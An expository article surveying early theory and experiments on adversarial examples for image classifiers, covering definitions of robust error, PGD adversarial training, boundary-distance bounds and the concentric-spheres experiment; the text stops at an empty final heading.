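# Adversarial examples and the robustness–accuracy trade-off: the early results and the dispute over them

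## Two ways to define a robust error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. For example, a neural network may correctly label a photograph of a school bus, but label it an ostrich after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. After researchers demonstrated this weakness in deep neural networks in 2013, they began to ask whether a classifier could be built without it, and what trade-offs that would require. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups argued that adversarial examples must exist for broad classes of problems, and that a classifier can resist them only by making more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Others replied that the supposed conflict depends on how a mistake is defined, and on artificial data unlike the data in real tasks. The dispute is hard to follow without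 exact definitions, partly because participants often used the same words for different quantities.

A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to every input x. Most of the theory also assumes a ground truth c, a function that gives the correct label of every possible input, including inputs that no data set contains. The standard error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) when x is drawn at random from the same source as the data. Standard accuracy is one minus the standard error. The decision boundary of h is the set of inputs where its prediction changes from one label to another.

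Defining a "small" change requires a measure of distance. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel at once as long as none changes by more than the limit. For strings of bits, the natural distance is the number of flipped bits. The perturbation ball B(x) contains all inputs within a fixed distance of x, and that distance is the perturbation size. Sizes measured with different distances are not directly comparable. For example, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 per pixel permits an ℓ2 change of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

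### The discovery in 2013

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network assign that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the gradient (here, how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the network's error). The search succeeded on every network and every image they tried. In one test, they altered a random selection of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065.

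Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a network with a test error of 1.54% to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. Adversarial examples made for this network also fooled a smaller one, which misclassified 20.3% of them but only 5% of images with random noise more than four times as large.

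Biggio, Corona and colleagues discovered the phenomenon independently through work on computer security, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017). Their attacker wants a malicious sample to pass as legitimate, and may change it only up to a maximum distance. The attack moves the sample step by step down the gradient of the classifier's score and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, projects the sample back onto its edge. They made a simple linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7 while limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, or about 6 levels out of 255 for each pixel. Their more serious target was software that detects malware in PDF files, which was easy to evade. *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces adversarial examples against linear classifiers back to still earlier work on spam filters.

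A spam message padded with innocent words is still spam, so security researchers did not have to ask whether the attack had changed the correct answer. For images, Szegedy and colleagues explicitly assumed that imperceptible changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. That assumption holds for the school bus, but much of the later theory concerns inputs for which it fails.

### Adversarial training

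The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues tried at once. They kept a pool of such examples, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the MNIST training data. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of that size with ordinary regularisation and about 1.3% with the best regularisation then in use. This first experiment therefore improved standard accuracy, but only when the researchers also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the method was too slow for general use at the time, since every new example required its own constrained optimisation. Their own attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction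 raises the network's loss (a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability).

The version of adversarial training that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim as one formula with two nested problems, where θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the label of x, and L for the loss:

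minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, z, y) over all z in B(x) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst input in the ball. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, to choose parameters for which even the worst input does little harm. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the single step with a smaller stride α:

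next z = projection onto B(x) of [ z + α · sign(gradient of L at z) ]

The attack starts at a random point in the ball. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2 within a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Training then adjusts the parameters as usual, but on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues'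 experiments.

Training of this kind greatly improves accuracy under attack. An MNIST network trained only on ordinary digits labelled 99.2% of the test set correctly, but only 6.4% after the single-step attack. The network trained against PGD still labelled 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran against it.

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail even when the ball contains an error. The bound also depends on the attacker's effort. The same MNIST network scored 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps. Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that there might be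 isolated worse points that no gradient method would find.

The label y in the formula belongs to the original image, and the network learns to give that label to every image in the ball. Adversarial training therefore already assumes a definition of error, under which any other label in the ball is wrong.

### Three comparisons

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what each one compares with the classifier's prediction h(z) at a perturbed input z. There are three candidates, and each gives a different risk, meaning the probability of a robust error at a random input x.

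Label-free stability: Pr[ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ]

Stability notion: Pr[ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

True-label notion: Pr[ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

Label-free stability compares the prediction with the classifier's own prediction at the original input and ignores correctness altogether. Under the stability notion every point in the ball must receive the original's correct label. The true-label notion holds each point to its own correct label, which may differ from the original's. Diochnos and colleagues call the three "prediction change", "corrupted instance" and "error region". Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of robust learning, uses "constant-in-the-ball" for the stability notion and "exact-in-the-ball" for the true-label notion. (Suggala and colleagues proposed a hybrid that counts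 an error only when the prediction is wrong by both standards.)

The stability notion has a structure that much of the later argument relies on. Suppose h makes a stability error at x. Either h already mislabels x itself, which is a standard error, or h labels x correctly and some other point z in the ball receives a different label. In the second case the prediction changes inside the ball, so x is a correctly labelled point close to the decision boundary. No input can fall under both descriptions, and every stability error falls under one of them. Hence

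robust error = Pr[ h(x) ≠ c(x) ] + Pr[ h(x) = c(x), and some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x) ]

Robust error can therefore never be smaller than standard error. A classifier's designer may also be able to reduce robust error by accepting more standard errors, if moving the boundary removes more points from the second group than it adds to the first. For this reason, TRADES, a training method from 2019, weights the two terms separately.

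The true-label risk can be split in the same way, except that the second group contains the correctly labelled points close to the error set, the set of all inputs that h mislabels. A classifier that agrees with the ground truth everywhere has an empty error set, so its true-label risk is zero however close its boundary runs to the data, though its stability risk may be large.

### A three-bit example

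In a simple example, each input is three bits, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the correct answer is the logical AND of the bits, so it is "yes" only for 111. The attacker may flip one bit. The two classifiers to compare are the correct function itself and a constant function that always answers "no".

The constant function mislabels only 111, so its standard error is 1/8. Its answer never changes, so flipping bits adds no stability errors and its stability risk is also 1/8. The correct function has a standard error of zero, but its answer changes when the attacker flips any bit of 111, or the single zero in 110, 101 or 011. These are four of the eight inputs, so its stability risk is 1/2. The constant function is therefore the better classifier under the stability notion.

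The true-label notion reverses the order. The correct function has zero risk because it gives every perturbed input that input's own correct label. The constant function has a risk of 1/2 because it mislabels 111, which the attacker can reach from the same four inputs.

| Classifier | Standard error | Label-free stability | Stability notion | True-label notion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AND | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
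| Constant "no" | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The stability notion can suit some purposes. Suppose that the flip is a corruption in transit and that the receiver wants to know the label of the message as sent. A receiver who gets 111 has four possible originals to consider (111, 110, 101 and 011), and three of them carry the label "no", so the receiver has good reason to answer "no". The same answer is false if the question is about 111 itself.

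The reversal is general, but its size depends on the problem. Gourdeau proves that for an AND of any number of bits, with uniform random inputs and one flip, the constant "no" has a lower stability risk than the correct function. The correct function's stability risk for k bits is (k + 1)/2^k, which is 1/2 for three bits but only about 1% for ten, because inputs near the boundary become rare. For parity, where the correct answer is whether the number of ones is odd, every flip changes the answer, so the correct function has a stability risk of 1 at any length, against 1/2 for a constant.

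Diochnos and colleagues compared the notions on classifiers learned from data, where both the learned classifier and the ground truth were ANDs of some of the input bits. They asked how many bit flips an attacker needs on average to produce an error. That number grows with the length of the learned AND under stability and label-free stability, but with the length of the shorter of the two ANDs under the true-label notion. If the learning algorithm keeps many irrelevant bits, as one classic algorithm for this problem tends to do, the learned AND outputs "no" on almost every input, and an attacker needs many flips to change the output to "yes". The classifier then looks very robust under both stability notions, although a few flips are enough to produce an input on which it is wrong.

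### When the notions agree

If no true label changes inside any ball, then c(z) = c(x) for every z that the attacker can reach, so the stability notion and the true-label notion count the same errors for every classifier. The ground truth then has zero risk under both. Label-free stability coincides with them only if h also labels all the original inputs correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, included the condition that true labels don't change in one of their definitions. For adversarial examples that resemble natural data, they required that the original label remain the most probable one at the perturbed input.

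Whether the condition holds depends on both the data and the perturbation size. Gourdeau contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as "boat" and "dog" lie well apart and a small change will not turn one into the other, with MNIST, where a few strokes can turn some threes into eights and some digits could be a one or a seven to begin with. The separation is the smallest distance between inputs of different classes. When it is less than twice the perturbation size, some balls around inputs of different classes overlap, and any label a classifier gives to a point in the overlap counts as a stability error for one of the two original inputs. When the separation is larger, these balls do not overlap, and some classifier can have zero stability risk. The ground truth may not be such a classifier, because its boundary can still pass through a ball where there are no data.

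Gourdeau sets out the differences between the two notions as follows.

| | Stability notion | True-label notion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ground truth always have zero risk? | No | Yes |
| Does the ground truth always minimise the risk? | No | Yes |
| Is a labelled sample enough to evaluate the risk on that sample? | Yes | No |
| What minimises the risk once the ball covers every input? | A constant function | The ground truth |

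The third row shows why experiments nearly always use the stability notion. To check a stability error, one needs only the original input's label, which the data set supplies, and the classifier, which one can query at will. No ground truth is required. If the same input can carry different labels on different occasions, one compares h(z) with whichever label came with x. The true-label notion requires the correct label of every point in every ball, and most of those points are outside any data set. Asking people to label them may not help, since the points may have no sensible label. Gourdeau cites Baum and Lang's 1992 observation that the handwritten characters a learning algorithm generated for its queries often looked meaningless to the human labellers. Gourdeau also proves that, under the true-label notion, no class of functions on bit strings beyond the most trivial is efficiently learnable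 from random examples alone if the data may follow any distribution.

Diochnos and colleagues accept the practical difficulty but still prefer the true-label notion. They think the stability risk can serve as an estimate where true labels are missing, but that ease of measurement should not determine what robustness means. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, instead works mainly with the stability notion and label-free stability, because the true class is usually unavailable outside the training set. She also warns that confusing the definitions leads to claims that only seem to contradict each other.

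Researchers also disagree about which definition some of the early papers used. Diochnos and colleagues place the work of Szegedy and colleagues under label-free stability, together with a 2018 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, and find the true-label notion implicit in a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues on data spread over a sphere. Gourdeau instead groups Gilmer with Fawzi and several others who require that a small perturbation not change a classifier's output. Diochnos's reading of Gilmer's paper seems better, because the paper's theorem takes a classifier that makes some errors and bounds the distance from a typical input to the nearest error. Fawzi's theorem bounds the distance to the nearest input where the prediction changes, and the new prediction may well be correct.

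## 2015 and 2016: how far data points lie from the decision boundary

The first theorems about adversarial examples were about the distance from data points to the decision boundary. An attacker has to move an input x across this boundary to change the classifier's prediction, so the smallest perturbation that works is as long as the distance from x to the boundary. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured robustness in two-class problems by the average of this ℓ2 distance over the data, which is a form of label-free stability, and asked how large that average could be.

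### Lines and brightness

Their running example is a set of square images with d pixels. Each image contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Line pixels have a base value of 1 and background pixels a base value of 0. Every pixel is then brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line and probably not notice the difference in brightness.

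A linear classifier, which adds up the pixels with fixed weights, cannot use the direction. Each pixel belongs to the line in one image out of √d, so its average value is 1/√d + a over the vertical images and 1/√d − a over the horizontal ones. If a were zero, the two averages would coincide, and no linear function could be positive on every image of one class and negative on every image of the other. With a above zero, brightness alone separates the classes. The function

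f(x) = (sum of all pixels) / √d − 1

equals a√d on every vertical image and −a√d on every horizontal one, so its sign gives the correct label every time. But an attacker can bring it to zero by subtracting a from each pixel of a vertical image, and this perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of only a√d. Fawzi and colleagues set a to 0.1/√d, which makes the norm 0.1 at any image size. In an image of 50 by 50 pixels, each pixel then changes by 0.002, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit picture.

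A quadratic classifier can multiply pixels together, which lets it compare them. For images of two by two pixels, with x1 above x2 in the left column and x3 above x4 in the right, they used

f(x) = x1x2 + x3x4 − x1x3 − x2x4 = (x1 − x4)(x2 − x3)

This equals 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, and the brightness a cancels out. The decision boundary consists of the images in which two diagonally opposite pixels are equal. The smallest perturbation that reaches it darkens one pixel of such a pair by 1/2 and brightens the other by 1/2. Its norm is 1/√2, or about 0.71, seven times the norm that fools the linear classifier, and the resulting image is halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line.

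Both classifiers have zero standard error, so testing them on ordinary images would not distinguish them. An accurate classifier could hardly be more robust than the quadratic one. The prediction must change somewhere on the straight path from a vertical image to a horizontal one. These images are only about 1.41 apart, so the average distance to the boundary cannot be much more than half of that.

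### The bounds for linear and quadratic classifiers

For a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Suppose that the classifier makes no errors and that the two classes are equally common. Then f is positive on the first class and negative on the second, so the average of |f| is half the difference between f's average over the first class and its average over the second. If μ1 and μ2 are the average inputs of the two classes, this equals ½ w·(μ1 − μ2). The average distance to the boundary is therefore ½ w·(μ1 − μ2) / ‖w‖, which is at most ½‖μ1 − μ2‖.

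Errors loosen the bound. At a mislabelled input f has the wrong sign, so the calculation subtracts |f| where it should add it, and the correction is 2|f|. If every input has a norm of at most M and b is zero, |f| / ‖w‖ cannot exceed M. Hence

average distance ≤ ½‖μ1 − μ2‖ + 2M · (standard error)

When b is not zero, the last term doubles. Fawzi and colleagues call ‖μ1 − μ2‖ the distinguishability of the task for linear classifiers. In the line example, the class means differ by 2a at every pixel, so the bound for a classifier that makes no errors is a√d. The brightness classifier reaches this bound, so it is the most robust linear classifier that makes no errors.

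For quadratic classifiers, which have the form f(x) = xᵀAx, the relevant averages are those of products of pixels. Let C1 be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xi·xj over the first class, and C2 the same matrix for the second class. Distinguishability is now ‖C1 − C2‖*, the sum of the singular values of the difference, which measures the overall size of a matrix. For equally common classes and inputs with a norm of at most 1, the bound is

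average distance ≤ 2 √( ½K‖C1 − C2‖* + 2K · (standard error) )

The constant K limits how much the highest and lowest values of f on inputs of norm 1 can differ in size, which excludes classifiers strongly biased towards one class. In the two-by-two line example, ‖C1 − C2‖* is 2 + 8a, whereas the class means are 4a apart. The quadratic bound therefore allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. However, the bound is a little over 2, well above the actual distance of 0.71.

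In both formulas, the upper limit on robustness rises with the standard error, so they allow a classifier that makes more mistakes to have a decision boundary further from the data. On a plot of robustness against error, Fawzi and colleagues marked a region that no linear classifier can reach. This is an early form of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but a higher limit does not show that any real classifier becomes more robust by giving up accuracy.

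### What the experiments found

To test the theory on real images, Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Some were trained to tell handwritten fours from fives, using 2,000 images, and others to tell aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using 1,000. Every image was scaled to a norm of 1. They tried linear, quadratic and cubic classifiers, as well as "RBF" classifiers, which compare an input with stored training examples and have a more flexible boundary when their width parameter is small. The distances below come from a search that can miss the shortest perturbation, so the true distances may be smaller.

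| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. On the digits, the most accurate classifier was also the most robust. On the photographs, every classifier was fragile, including those that were about 85% accurate.

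The bounds explain only part of this. For the digits, half the distance between the class means is 0.14. Adding the term for the linear classifier's 4.8% training error (and taking b as zero) gives 0.24, three times the measured distance. For the photographs, the same sum is 0.06 + 0.29 = 0.35, nearly as large as the gap between the classes, so the theorem barely constrains a linear classifier with that many errors. Something else must explain why its boundary lay only 0.04 from the data. The quadratic bounds are weaker. Even with no errors they are 1.4 and 0.87, which exceed the limits of 0.72 and 0.39 on the average distance for any classifier that labels all its training images correctly, since its boundary must lie somewhere between each image and the nearest one of the other class.

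Fawzi and colleagues also trained convolutional neural networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, stopping early where necessary so that each had an error of about 35%. Adding a second hidden layer made the networks considerably more robust, but a third added little. Changing the number of feature maps (the parallel filters within a layer) made almost no difference. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, two much deeper networks for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the smallest perturbation that changed the classification averaged only 0.3% of the norm of the image.

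### Too inflexible or too linear?

Fawzi and colleagues concluded from these results that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for their task. They presented this as an alternative to the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that linearity causes the vulnerability. Suppose an attacker may change each of n pixels by at most ε. The best attack on a linear function moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. This changes the output by εnm, where m is the average absolute weight. The change in output grows with n even though ε stays fixed, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

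Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers build them from nearly linear units to make them easier to train. As evidence, they cited the success of their single-step attack, which is exact for a two-class linear classifier but only approximate for a deep network. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units. They also reported that RBF networks, which are much less linear, resist such attacks better.

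The two explanations agree that a suitable nonlinear classifier should do better than the brightness classifier, which is both too linear and too inflexible. They differ over the role of the data. Under the 2015 bound, a linear classifier can be robust in any number of dimensions if the class means are far enough apart, whereas the calculation with ε and n does not include the classes. Fawzi's account is therefore more complete for linear classifiers.

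Inflexibility is a less convincing explanation for the vulnerability of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate practically any function, including one that stays constant near every training example, but ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function. The cubic classifier's poor results on photographs and the tiny perturbations that fooled VGG-19 also suggest that flexibility alone is not enough. Fawzi and colleagues themselves named better training as a possible remedy, alongside more flexible classifiers, and Mądry and colleagues later pursued it with adversarial training.

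### Random, semi-random and worst-case noise

Szegedy and colleagues had found that networks tolerate random noise far larger than the perturbations that fool them. The 2015 paper proved that for linear classifiers the ratio of the two sizes grows like √d. In the line example with 2,500 pixels, random noise can be at least 15 times as long as the worst-case perturbation and still have at most a 1% chance of changing the prediction.

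Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to nonlinear classifiers and to semi-random noise, which covers the range between random and worst-case noise. With random noise, the direction is random and the attacker chooses only how far to go along it. With worst-case noise, the attacker also chooses the direction. With semi-random noise, the attacker looks for the shortest successful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. Random noise is the case m = 1, and worst-case noise is the case m = d.

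For a flat boundary the relation between these distances follows from elementary geometry. Let f(x) = w·x + b again. A perturbation r changes f by w·r, so the most efficient direction is along w, and the worst-case perturbation has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. Inside a subspace S only the part of w that lies in S is any use to the attacker. Write this projection as Pw. The shortest successful perturbation in S has length |f(x)| / ‖Pw‖, and therefore

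(shortest perturbation in S) / (worst-case perturbation) = ‖w‖ / ‖Pw‖

The last step is to find how much projection onto a random subspace shortens a fixed vector. By symmetry, we can instead project a random vector of length 1 onto a fixed subspace by keeping only its first m coordinates. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d. The m squares we keep add up to m/d on average, so the projection is about √(m/d) long and the ratio is about √(d/m).

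With m = 1, the ratio is about √d. ImageNet photographs at the usual resolution have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so random noise must be nearly 400 times as long as the worst-case perturbation. With m at 1% of d, the ratio is only 10, so an attacker confined to a random hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the worst-case one. This longer perturbation may still be too faint to see.

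The ratio is quite predictable when m is large. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a single flat boundary and a subspace of at least 250 dimensions, the ratio lies within about 15% of √(d/m) with at least 90% probability. For one random direction, the range guaranteed at that probability is much wider, from about 0.3 to 33 times √d, because the direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

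### Curved boundaries

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so the general theorem needs a limit on its curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, imagine the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side. Let q be the radius of the smallest such ball, over both sides and all points of the boundary. The curvature is 1/q, which is zero for a flat boundary and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. If r is the worst-case distance from the input to this boundary, the theorem requires

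r / q ≤ 0.2 · m/d

up to a factor that is close to 1 when m is large. The semi-random distance is then between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) times the worst-case distance, with high probability. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, and only to classes whose boundaries are close enough to matter. It therefore ignores the sharp corners where the boundaries of several classes meet.

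The factor m/d arises because an attacker confined to a random subspace must travel about r√(d/m), where r is the worst-case distance. Over that distance, a boundary of radius q bends away from a flat one by about r²d / (2mq). The flat calculation holds only if this deviation is small compared with r, so when m is 1% of d, q must be at least 500 times r.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring both distances at 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and data set, with a new random subspace for every image. LeNet is a small early network, and VGG-F is another ImageNet network. The table gives the measured ratio divided by √(d/m), with its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means the measurement matches the prediction perfectly.

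| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages agree closely with the prediction. The spread is largest for MNIST, where a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight. A further demonstration used a subspace made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, with a dimension of about d/228. Such a subspace is not strictly random, but a faint pattern of these words, invisible in the final picture, was enough to change a network's label.

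This agreement is only indirect evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat. The authors could not compute the curvature in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, each containing the worst-case perturbation and one random direction. In those slices the boundary was almost straight away from the corners, and an estimate of its curvature there satisfied the theorem's condition even when m was a thousandth of d. A later survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), shows other slices near a data point in which the boundary is highly curved. The theorem defines curvature by the most curved place on the boundary, so one such slice could be enough to violate the condition. The √(d/m) law probably also holds in cases that the proof doesn't cover.

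### What the distances leave open

The 2016 theorem gives a ratio between two distances but does not prove that the smaller one, the worst-case distance, is small. The theorem would also hold for a classifier whose boundary was far from every input, and random noise would then have to be even larger to change the classification. Experiments had shown that the worst-case distance is small for ordinary networks. The 2015 bounds limit the distance itself, but only for two simple families of classifiers, and often loosely. Attempts to prove a limit for much broader classes of classifiers followed in 2018, including one by Fawzi with other co-authors.

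No perturbation can change the output of a constant classifier, so any proof that adversarial examples are inevitable must assume something about accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues excluded constant classifiers by assumption in 2015, and their bounds depend on the classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs. The 2016 theorem has no term for accuracy.

Both papers also count any change of prediction, even when the new prediction is correct. In 2015 Fawzi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by assuming that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged if it is no longer than a tenth of the average distance to the nearest image of the other class. They admitted that any such rule is a substitute for human judgement and that no single norm suits every task. To illustrate this, they drew a basketball, a football and an umbrella in such similar shades that no pixel differed by as much as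 0.11 between any two pictures. Under an ℓ∞ limit of that size, all three would count as the same object.

Their upper bounds also hold under the stability notion. A correctly labelled input has the same distance under either definition, and for a mislabelled input the distance to an error is zero, so the average distance cannot be larger. The bounds no longer apply under the true-label notion. In the two-by-two example, an attacker who pushes a vertical line past the halfway point may have produced an image that is closer to a horizontal line, in which case the quadratic classifier's new label is arguably right.

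### Later work on random and adversarial perturbations

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested the law by measuring the share of attacks that succeed rather than distances. They ran PGD inside random subspaces against networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and counted an attack as successful whenever the prediction differed from the original label. For ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d), as the 2016 result would suggest. For ℓ∞ perturbations it depended on ε·m/d. An attacker who can change only a random 1% of the pixel values therefore needs an ε 100 times as large for ℓ∞, and 10 times as large for ℓ2, to succeed as often as one who can change all of them. The ℓ∞ factor follows from the linearity explanation, because 1% of the values contribute on average only 1%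 of the sum of the absolute weights.

Godfrey and colleagues derived both rules from a linear classifier and took the close fit as evidence that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour. That inference is reasonable for random subspaces, but attackers seldom choose theirs at random. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) proved lower bounds on an attack's success that depend on the input's distance to the boundary, as estimated from the gradient, and on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. A random subspace captures a fraction of about √(m/d). If the gradients at many inputs point in similar directions, a subspace of very few dimensions built from those directions can capture far more. The √(d/m) factor therefore overstates the difficulty for an attacker who knows something about the classifier.

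For purely random noise, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the chance of crossing a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance r and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius s, this chance is at most

½ (1 − r²/s²)^(d/2)

which shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their experiments with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of the vulnerable images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one trial changed the label on 2.6% of the images, and with perturbations up to ten times as long, on 41%. On ImageNet the figure at ten times was only 2.5% for one network and 1.4% for another.

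Noise is evidently a poor way of finding adversarial examples, but the CIFAR-10 figures are much higher than a flat boundary would allow. With 3,072 values per image and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the formula gives about one chance in ten million per trial, so 2,000 trials should find an error on at most one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries bend towards the data at that range, or the attack, which searched in only one direction, often missed a closer error. Sutton and colleagues also showed that the contrast between noise and adversarial perturbations depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. In an artificial problem where that gap shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, random noise keeps a fixed chance of changing the label.

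The same geometry explains why training on noisy images offers little protection. Random noise raises a linear function's output as often as it lowers it, so most noisy copies of an image are no harder to label than the original. When Goodfellow and his co-authors trained maxout networks on MNIST with random noise, the networks mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Sutton and colleagues also found that training on CIFAR-10 with even large random perturbations did little to reduce vulnerability, and that it caused a large drop in standard accuracy.

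## 2018: small error rates and nearby errors in high dimensions

The 2015 bounds covered only linear and quadratic classifiers. In 2018 several groups proved limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, by making assumptions about the data instead. Their proofs all rely on the geometric fact that, in many high-dimensional spaces, any set containing more than a tiny share of the points lies close to nearly all the others. If a classifier's errors form such a set, most correctly labeled inputs have an error nearby.

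### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in *Adversarial Spheres* (later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*), using an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, drawn uniformly from one of two equally likely spheres around the origin, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The correct answer depends only on the distance from the origin, so a classifier that compares this distance with 1.15 makes no errors. It also has no robust errors at a perturbation size of 0.15, as Głuch and Urbanke (2019) note in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*.

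Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors. To look for errors that random testing had missed, they used a variant of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. This keeps the point on its original sphere, so its true label cannot change, and the same errors count under both the stability and true-label notions. The search found errors from typical starting points. The mean distance to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart.

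This result contradicted a common explanation at the time, that adversarial examples lie outside the region where real data occur, because the errors on the spheres are exactly as probable as any other input. When the attack could leave the inner sphere, it found points labelled "outer" at an average distance of only 0.08. These points were on average 1.07 from the origin, about halfway between the inner sphere and the ideal boundary.

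The effect depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a network trained on just 100 points made no visible errors. The attack also found no errors in up to about 60 dimensions, though it may have missed some. During training, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7 in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 in 500 dimensions.

### Wrong coefficients and correct answers

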